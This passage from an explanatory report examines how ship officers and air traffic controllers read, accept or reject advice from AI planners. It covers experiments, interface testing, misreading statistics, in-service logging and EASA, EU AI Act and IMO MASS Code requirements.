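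People can choose before seeing advice even when time is very short. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public had 7 or 10 seconds to identify partly or fully obscured aircraft. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation attributed to a person or an AI, and could then change their answer. Recording both answers distinguishes people misled by bad advice from those who were already wrong, and shows who rejected good advice. But everyone answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether this improves the final decision.

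On a ship, the officer could make the first choice with a single tap on "port", "starboard", "slow down" or "hold course" before the planner's route appears. If the officer's choice and the planner's agree, the officer only has to check the details. If they disagree, the screen can show which vessel accounts for the difference. The advice should appear automatically after a set time so that an officer who cannot decide still gets help. However, people may become attached to their first choice and refuse a better one. The measure also does not suit TCAS resolution advisories, which pilots must follow at once.

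A delay that doesn't first ask the operator to choose a manoeuvre is easier to build but weaker, because the operator may just wait for the answer. It also uses up some of the ship's remaining room to manoeuvre. If a designer delays the proposal, the warning about the other vessel should still appear at once, so that the operator can look at that vessel while waiting.

There is little direct evidence that showing several options helps. Some students and officers in the ship studies asked for alternatives, but nobody measured whether a list would have improved their decisions. The options should differ in ways that matter to a navigator, such as passing ahead or astern, since five slightly different turns to starboard would take time to read without offering much choice.

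Training with planted errors has better support. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested 24 people using an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly, but still not completely. The experiment was small and did not involve vehicles. In ship training, an instructor could remove a fishing boat from the planner's list but leave it visible through the simulator window. Trainees would then practise checking the list against what they can see, because the planner's own reasons cannot reveal a boat it has missed.

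If half the training advice is wrong, trainees may learn to refuse everything. Instructors should therefore include plenty of good advice, some of it unusual, and count the good proposals that trainees reject or make worse as well as the bad ones they miss. Instructors should plant errors only in a simulator, because a false recommendation on a real bridge could cause an accident.

### Controllers who refused their own solutions

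Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst investigated why air traffic controllers refuse good advice. In their experiment, which Westin (2017) describes in full in *Strategic Conformance*, 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved short simulated conflicts between aircraft without help. Two weeks later, the researchers gave them the same conflicts again, but rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points so that nobody would recognise the conflicts.

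This time the screen showed a recommended turn, change of speed or both, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the 512 recommendations came from the controller's own earlier solutions and half from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. The controllers believed that the advice came from automation.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
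|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 recommendations that were based on their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* gives the number as 61.) Afterwards they said they had not recognised any of them.

All the recommendations would have solved the conflict, so controllers were rejecting workable advice whenever they refused one. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they could replace one safe solution with another. The main drawback was delay, as controllers took longer to reject advice (6.9 seconds) than to accept it (4.7 seconds). Because none of the advice was unsafe, the experiment also could not test whether controllers would have caught a bad recommendation that resembled their own work.

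Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suspects that they did not fully evaluate the advice under pressure, and several said they felt "driven" by the display when they were busy. This did no harm in the experiment, but with a less reliable planner the same habit would lead controllers to accept more bad advice when they had the least time to correct it.

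### Why they refused them

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why controllers might reject advice that matches their own past solutions. One possibility was that controllers do not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Fourteen Swedish controllers each solved one crossing conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one measure across all four attempts, such as whether the aircraft they turned passed ahead of the other or behind it. But only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other may therefore still dislike the details of their own earlier solution.

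A second explanation is that some of the "own" solutions in the original experiment were, as Westin and colleagues report, averages of a controller's repeated attempts rather than exact copies. A controller who rejected one of these averages was not strictly disagreeing with himself.

The third possibility was a prejudice against machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so the test could hardly reveal a difference in acceptance. They rated the supposedly human solutions as safer and closer to their own, although both labels were applied to the same solutions. Two participants reported accepting advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that operators think the advice is good.

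Inconsistency and the averaged solutions seem the likelier causes, but none of these tests repeated the original refusals under conditions that could separate them.

### Matching advice to the operator's style

If controllers accept their own solutions more readily, a planner could learn each person's style and recommend what that person would have done. The case for this is strongest when several manoeuvres are equally safe and there is no agreed way to rank them. Matching then saves the time operators would spend disputing advice over a preference. Westin and colleagues also see matching as a way to introduce a new system, because people may need to use it before they trust it but be unwilling to use it until they do. They propose starting with closely matched advice and moving towards better solutions as trust grows.

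One objection to a planner that copies people is that it also copies their mistakes and hides better manoeuvres they have not thought of. Westin adds that matching can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs. It may also make handovers harder if each controller's software solves conflicts differently.

Matching also makes agreement less informative. Suppose that an officer must choose between two manoeuvres, only one of which is safe. The officer is right 80 per cent of the time, an independent planner is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

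$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 97\%.$$

If the planner copies the officer, they always agree and the chance remains 80 per cent, so the officer becomes more confident without learning anything. The proposal to reduce matching later has a related weakness, since the officer would keep the trust he formed while the planner was agreeing with him.

The measured benefits are also less consistent than the first experiment suggested. In the follow-up, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matched recommendations, compared with 12 of 18 from a colleague. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, then tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each received advice based on their own style, the group's style, or an optimising planner that ignored both.

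Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, where they rated it as closest to their own solution, but least in one Swedish scenario. The optimised advice in Italy came early and aimed to keep the aircraft 6 to 8 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10. The personal advice was only a rough copy of each controller's approach, because the researchers had just six earlier solutions per controller for each conflict and most controllers had varied their approach. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results support this only in some scenarios.

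The passing distance mattered more consistently. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the distance in the optimised advice generally responded to it more favourably. The researchers therefore suggest letting controllers adjust this distance while the planner optimises the rest. A ship's officer could likewise set the passing distance he wants, above the company's minimum. This would remove one common reason for refusing good advice without training the planner to copy the officer's choice of manoeuvre.

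In the same experiment, controllers could also "nudge" a recommendation by changing the heading slightly before they accepted it. An officer who can turn 35 degrees instead of the proposed 30 doesn't have to reject the whole plan. The planner should check the adjusted manoeuvre before it begins, because a small change may bring the ship closer to a third vessel.

### How navigators describe such advice

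Professionals' accounts of their decisions help explain why they accept or dismiss advice, but do not show how often they are right. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students. Before the interviews, they sailed through traffic in a bridge simulator with and without Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system that suggests changes of course or speed.

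Participants liked AIM most when it agreed with them. One called it his "buddy" and another compared it to a co-pilot. When it disagreed early in an encounter, they strongly criticised it and soon stopped treating it as useful, but they were more tolerant of later differences if it had agreed at first. People may therefore trust a planner too much because it agreed with them early on, or ignore its good advice for the rest of an encounter because it disagreed.

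The navigators thought the "play ahead" feature, which simulates how traffic will develop after a manoeuvre, contributed most to safety. The deck officer students had asked for the same thing. The simulation gives the officer something specific to check, although AIM assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed. The navigators all said the system lacked seamanship, which for them included considering how a manoeuvre affects everyone else in the area.

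Before the trial, 15 of the 19 navigators already had a positive attitude to such support. The navigators also gave their opinions in groups of three, so they could have influenced one another. A companion report by Weber, Aylward and colleagues, *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, added questionnaires and an evaluation of the ships' tracks, but its main conclusion is again about how navigators perceived AIM.

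*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar hopes and worries among a wider group. The survey ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and received 66 complete responses, about half from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of two encounters and described what they would do, then saw the images again with an AI assistant's decision and the factors behind it.

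Most survey respondents disagreed with negative descriptions of the assistant, such as "deceptive", but were neutral about positive ones. They trusted it about equally in a simple encounter and a crowded one, and there were no clear differences by age or sea experience. Some thought the assistant would give young officers confidence. Others feared that juniors would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic, or that faulty or jammed sensors would produce wrong advice.

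Respondents generally said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. The assistant was always correct and most respondents had already reached suitable decisions, so they had little reason to change their minds and no bad advice to resist. The survey therefore cannot show whether they would catch an error or accept a correction.

Their worry about junior officers is another reason for choosing first, at least when there is time. A junior who commits to a manoeuvre before seeing the planner's gets practice in every encounter, and an instructor could use the saved choices to check whether his judgement was improving. Officers may find the extra step annoying, as Buçinca's participants did, so poor ratings alone would not be a good reason for a company to drop it.

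## Testing the interface and monitoring it in use

Earlier experiments on TCAS, convoys and ship planners can help a designer anticipate likely faults, but they cannot show how people will read a new message. The designer can find out with four tests. First, people read the message and state what they think it advises them to do. They then do the same under time pressure. Next, operators work through full simulations in which some of the advice is wrong. Finally, they use the interface in real traffic under supervision. Starting with the cheapest test saves money and makes later results easier to interpret, because an error caused by misleading wording can look like poor judgement in the simulator.

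### Asking people what they would do

For the first test, the designer needs intended operators who have never seen the design. They look at the message exactly as it will appear and show what they would do, preferably by setting a course on a dial, because a multiple-choice question would include the correct reading among its options. The designer also asks when they would start the turn and who would make it.

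An answer is a failure if it would lead to a different manoeuvre from the planner's or leave nobody making it. For "Alter 20 starboard" on a heading of 350 degrees, the correct answer is to approve a turn to 010 degrees, starting now. An officer who sets 020 has failed, and so has one who sets 010 but thinks the autopilot is already turning. The designer should write down the correct answers before the test, because odd answers are easy to excuse afterwards. The designer should also record "I don't know" separately, because operators who know they have not understood can still ask.

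If one person in ten misreads the message, that is reason enough to change the wording and test again. If all ten read it correctly, the true misreading rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The test also leaves out the conditions of real use, since people who are asked to read a message will notice it and have no other tasks to distract them.

### Repeating the test under time pressure

In the second test, people see the same messages for only as long as a real encounter would allow, while also answering the radio or watching other traffic. They respond with the real controls or a copy of them. The designer mixes port and starboard, and climbs and descents, so that nobody can succeed by guessing the most common answer.

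A first movement in the wrong direction counts as a failure even if the person corrects it a second later. As with the old TCAS errors, people may not notice their own mistake, so the evidence has to come from recorded control inputs rather than the participant's account. A correct response that comes too late is also a failure. The designer has to set the time limit in advance, based on the distance the vehicles need to pass safely.

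This test still cannot show whether an officer would notice the message three hours into a quiet watch. All the advice in the test is good, so it also cannot show whether people would catch bad advice.

### Simulating encounters with planted errors

The third test needs a full simulator and advice that is sometimes wrong. Before it starts, several experts should independently judge whether each proposal calls for an intervention. The experiment with deck officer students used three experts, and its method excludes any encounter on which they disagree. Without that rule, an operator could fail the test for a judgement that some experts share.

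Operators can fail by accepting a wrong proposal, by replacing a sound one with something worse, or by taking over and then creating a new danger. The designer has to report these failures separately. For example, one of the seven students took over in all four encounters with a poor route, which looks excellent on its own, but also took over in three of the four with an acceptable route.

After each run, the experimenter asks the operator what they thought the message meant, to distinguish misreadings from deliberate decisions to reject the advice. Asking during the run would make the operator look at the message again, which might correct the misreading being studied.

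Planted errors also change how people behave. If a planner is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, its errors are too rare to study in a simulator session. Experimenters therefore plant far more, and people who have just caught one error check the next proposal more carefully. So operators will probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would after months of good advice. Starting with a long run of sound proposals reduces this difference a little, and the designer can report responses to the first error separately.

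Test samples are also usually small. If 24 officers each receive two wrong proposals and together accept half of the 48, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 36 to 64 per cent, even if every decision is independent.

### A supervised trial

In the last test, operators use the interface in real traffic while an experienced supervisor watches independently and can take over. IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* aim to ensure that trials of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) are conducted safely, securely and with regard for the environment. IMO's later *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) lets a flag state issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area, but only after the individual systems have passed their tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results.

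Any action opposite to the advice is a failure, as is any encounter where the supervisor has to step in because of a misunderstanding. Nobody can safely plant wrong advice in this trial, so it provides little evidence of how well operators reject it. The supervisor also makes the trial less like normal service, because people tend to be more careful when watched.

IMO asks for extra safeguards during such tests, such as running the ship in a different mode from the final design. This precaution is sensible but can hide a misreading. If the planner waits for approval during the trial but acts unless vetoed once in service, an officer who has learned that nothing happens without approval will wrongly expect the same on the first day of service. The designer should repeat the first two tests in the final mode, with particular attention to who makes the turn.

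### Why ratings are not enough

Asking operators whether an interface is clear and whether they trust it is much easier, but a person who has misread a message without noticing will say that it was clear. The students whose interventions brought ships dangerously close together thought they had understood the situation. Across all seven students, there was no clear link between how well they said they understood the system's reasoning and how accurately they intervened, though with so few students only a strong link would have been visible. Similarly, the most accurate group in the convoy experiment gave the agent the lowest usability rating.

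Trust is also a poor target because a good interface should raise it when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, and an average score hides the difference. An explanation that warns of a malfunction has done its job, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, points out in its concept paper on machine learning that such an explanation will not increase the user's trust. Mehmeti and colleagues suggest that their bar charts will enhance trust in a neural network, but even if they did, someone would still have to measure whether controllers read the charts correctly.

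Ratings can still show that officers find a confirmation step irritating and may look for a way round it, or that they would switch the planner off. The four officers who tried contrastive explanations gave useful criticism of this kind.

### When misreading becomes the main problem

A buyer might reasonably ask whether all this testing is worth the cost, or whether the money would be better spent on a more accurate planner. Let $e$ be the proportion of advice that is wrong, $h$ the proportion of wrong advice that operators accept, and $m$ the proportion of correct advice that they misread into a wrong action. The proportion of wrong joint decisions is

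$$W = eh + (1-e)m.$$

Suppose that 2 per cent of the advice is wrong, operators accept half of it, and they misread 1 per cent of the correct advice. Then

$$W = 0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01 = 0.0198.$$

| | Planner wrong 2% of the time | Planner wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Correct advice misread | 0.98% | 1.00% |
| All wrong joint decisions | 1.98% | 1.10% |
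| Share due to misreading | 49% | 91% |

With the first planner, misreading causes about half of the wrong joint decisions. The second planner makes a tenth as many errors, but wrong joint decisions fall by less than half, and misreading causes about 91 per cent of those that remain. Keeping the first planner and cutting misreading from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would give the same rate of wrong joint decisions, 1.10 per cent. Changing a label may well be cheaper than building the second planner.

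The percentages are invented. The formula depends on the assumptions that operators always find a good manoeuvre when they reject wrong advice, never reject good advice they have understood, and never do the right thing by luck after misreading wrong advice. It also gives all wrong decisions equal weight.

The calculation also assumes that the rates of acceptance and misreading stay fixed as the planner improves, but people may check a better planner less. If they accepted 90 per cent of the second planner's wrong advice instead of half, misreading would still account for about 85 per cent of the wrong decisions. A more serious problem is that misreading and planner error may both occur mostly in crowded encounters, so a designer with enough data should do the calculation separately for simple and difficult traffic.

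### How many readings are enough

If 300 people each read a message and nobody misreads it, the true misreading rate could still be close to 1 per cent. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce 300 correct readings in a row 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a test produces no errors, dividing three by the number of readings gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 readings without an error.

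The readings must be independent, and 30 officers who each read ten messages do not provide 300 independent readings. An officer who misunderstands one message is more likely to misunderstand the next. If each person gives $k$ readings and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of readings is worth roughly

$$\frac{300}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten readings each and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 107, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 3 per cent. More officers are therefore worth more than extra messages for the same officers.

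Comparing two versions also takes more people than designers may expect. Suppose that a designer hopes a new wording will cut misreadings from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. With rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, the number of readings for each version is

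$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 284.$$

In a test of that size, the designer would expect about 14 misreadings of the old version and three of the new one. The formula is an approximation that becomes less reliable at counts this low, and a more cautious version gives about 330 readings. For a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the first formula gives about 4,700 readings per version.

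A simple reading test can reach 300 people, especially online, but most supervised trials cannot, including simulator studies with seven students or four officers. Small studies are useful for finding out how people go wrong, because one misreading with a clear explanation is enough to justify a change, but they cannot show that a misreading is rare.

### Examining AI controllers like trainees

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed Hawk and Falcon using an adapted version of the regulated training for new controllers. These were the two agents that controllers had commented on for Procter and colleagues. The training was the five-month basic course that the air traffic service NATS gives its trainees, which follows requirements from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

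Designers could run about 30 practice exercises as often as they liked, but they could not see the examination exercises. In the examination, an agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute runs. Instructors graded every run and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

| Agent and date of test | Reached the standard in | Fell short in |
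|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The researchers left out the course's other two competencies, communication and human factors. A trainee must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, so even the improved Hawk failed. The assessors reported that neither agent had let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so both would have scored perfectly on a simple count of lost separations. But trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart if no further instruction follows, and both agents repeatedly failed to do this. Hawk's assessors recorded six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

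Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is far better than chance, but low enough to justify several graded runs and a separate assessor. The instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

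The examination covers very little of how agents and people interact. The agents sent their instructions straight to the simulator through software, so they did not have to use radio phrases or answer pilots, and no controller had to approve their proposals. Carvell and colleagues leave human factors to future work that they call critical. Hawk's better grades in August are evidence that it controlled traffic better, but a controller might still misread its advice.

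If an instruction is safe only when a second one follows on time, a controller has no time to query the second or recover from a misunderstanding. The failures under "Safety" could therefore matter more with a person in the loop than they did in the test, although nobody has measured this.

A natural extension would be to put a controller between the agent and the pilots. Some of the agent's proposals would be wrong, and the controller would say what each one meant before passing it on. Instructors could then grade the controller and agent together by the same standard.

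### What to record in service

Even a well-tested interface will be used by people and in traffic that the tests did not include. A fleet operator therefore needs records that can reveal a misreading. Flight recordings, along with other reports, exposed the pattern of wrong responses to TCAS.

EASA's concept paper includes an objective, EXP-09, to record the data needed to explain both the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Recording should begin no later than when the system starts operating and continue until it stops. The data should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the system and the user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the operator's workstation.

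For manoeuvre advice, the record needs to include at least the message as displayed, with the mode, the units, the surrounding symbols and the time it appeared. If the record contains only the planner's internal output, such as "-3,300 feet a minute", a reviewer cannot tell that the pilot saw only "-33". For a remote agent, like the one in Austin, the record should also include the camera picture.

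The second is the operator's response and its timing. Approval, refusal, a request for more information and silence each need a separate entry. Turning the wheel also counts as a response, even if the officer has not pressed a button.

The third is any action in the opposite direction, which software can detect automatically. Let $x_0$ be the heading or vertical speed when the message appeared, $x^*$ the advised value and $x(t)$ the value a short time later. The software flags the encounter if

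$$(x(t)-x_0)(x^*-x_0) < 0$$

and the change is larger than the normal error in the measurement. If a ship on 350 degrees receives advice to steer 010 and is heading 340 half a minute later, the advised change is +20 degrees and the actual change is −10, so the product is negative. The software has to measure angles the short way round the compass, or it will take the advised turn for one of 340 degrees to port. If the ship is heading 355, she is turning slowly but in the right direction. Comparing her with 010 at a fixed moment would repeat the scoring mistake that made early figures for "Level off" look so alarming.

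This check misses an officer who turns the right way but too far, so the log should also flag large overshoots. The check needs a separate rule for advice to keep the present course, where any substantial turn is a departure. It also cannot distinguish a misreading from a deliberate choice. A short question after the encounter, such as "What did the message tell you to do?", would settle many cases. People will answer honestly only if they know who will see the answer and that it will not be used to punish them.

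The log must include ordinary encounters as well as incidents, because calculating a rate requires the total number of encounters. Suppose a fleet displays 10,000 proposals a year and officers normally act in the opposite direction ten times. If they do so 20 times in the year after a software update, the company should look for a change in the message, the planner or the traffic, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about 0.35 per cent of the time. A fleet with 100 proposals a year could not detect a change of this size and would have to pool its records with those of other fleets.

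### What European aviation guidance requires

The rules on human understanding range from binding law to drafts, and their scope is often narrower than their titles suggest.

| Text | Main scope | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation | Guidance, published March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more AI techniques | Draft, published 3 June 2026 |
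| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal, published 10 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general, with special treatment for aviation | Law, in force since 1 August 2024, with duties applying in phases |
| IMO MASS Code | Certain autonomous or remotely operated cargo ships | Non-mandatory, from 1 July 2026 |

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can still matter to a manufacturer because the agency may refer to it in an individual certification project. Existing interface rules are enough for systems that only improve the information a person receives. A system that suggests a diversion or a route belongs to the next level, where the user needs explanations that support a decision. The paper proposes judging these explanations by whether they are understandable, relevant,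 timely, valid and at the right level of detail.

Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so it excludes planners that use a fixed formula, even if their messages are just as easy to misread. EASA (2026) has proposed extending the paper to other techniques, including symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August 2026.

Older rules already cover much of the cockpit. Certification specification CS 25.1302 requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to design flight decks that help prevent crew errors and let crews manage those that still occur. However, according to EASA, the main European regulation on air traffic management does not require equipment design to include human factors. It does require a safety assessment of changes, including their effect on people.

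In September, EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested they ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A simulation with planted errors would give applicants evidence to support their answer.

### What the AI Act changes

The AI Act is the only binding law among the new texts. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Together, these requirements come close to a legal duty to prevent misreading, but neither article sets an acceptable misreading rate.

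These duties do not apply directly to aviation. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so future aviation rules on AI must take the duties into account. Marine equipment and motor vehicles have similar arrangements under their own laws. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act, which sets out these duties.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but the agency's September account of its recent work mentions only the first proposal. A manufacturer can therefore use the drafts to prepare its evidence, but should not describe an aircraft system as approved under Article 14.

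### What the code for autonomous ships asks for

The non-mandatory MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS (the main international convention on safety at sea) and the remote centres that operate them. It applies where a flag state finds other rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft.

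The code applies to a ship if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. More automation alone is not enough. A planner that only advises an officer on a crewed bridge is a borderline case, so a buyer should ask the flag state before relying on the code or ignoring it.

One of the code's objectives is to require human oversight and control while ensuring that people and autonomous systems work together effectively. It defines situational awareness by the usual three steps and has sections on human-centred design, data logging, transparency and explainability. IMO also asks companies to reassess how a ship operates after changes to hardware, software or management. It gives the example of a remote centre approved to control one ship, where a new review may be needed if the centre takes on a second. The same operators would then read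 messages from two planners, and a test with one ship would not show whether they could tell the two ships' messages apart.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a buyer can set a limit on misreading in the contract, such as no more than one misreading in 500 independent readings by officers who have not seen the design. Meeting that limit would keep the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the misreading rate just below 1 per cent.
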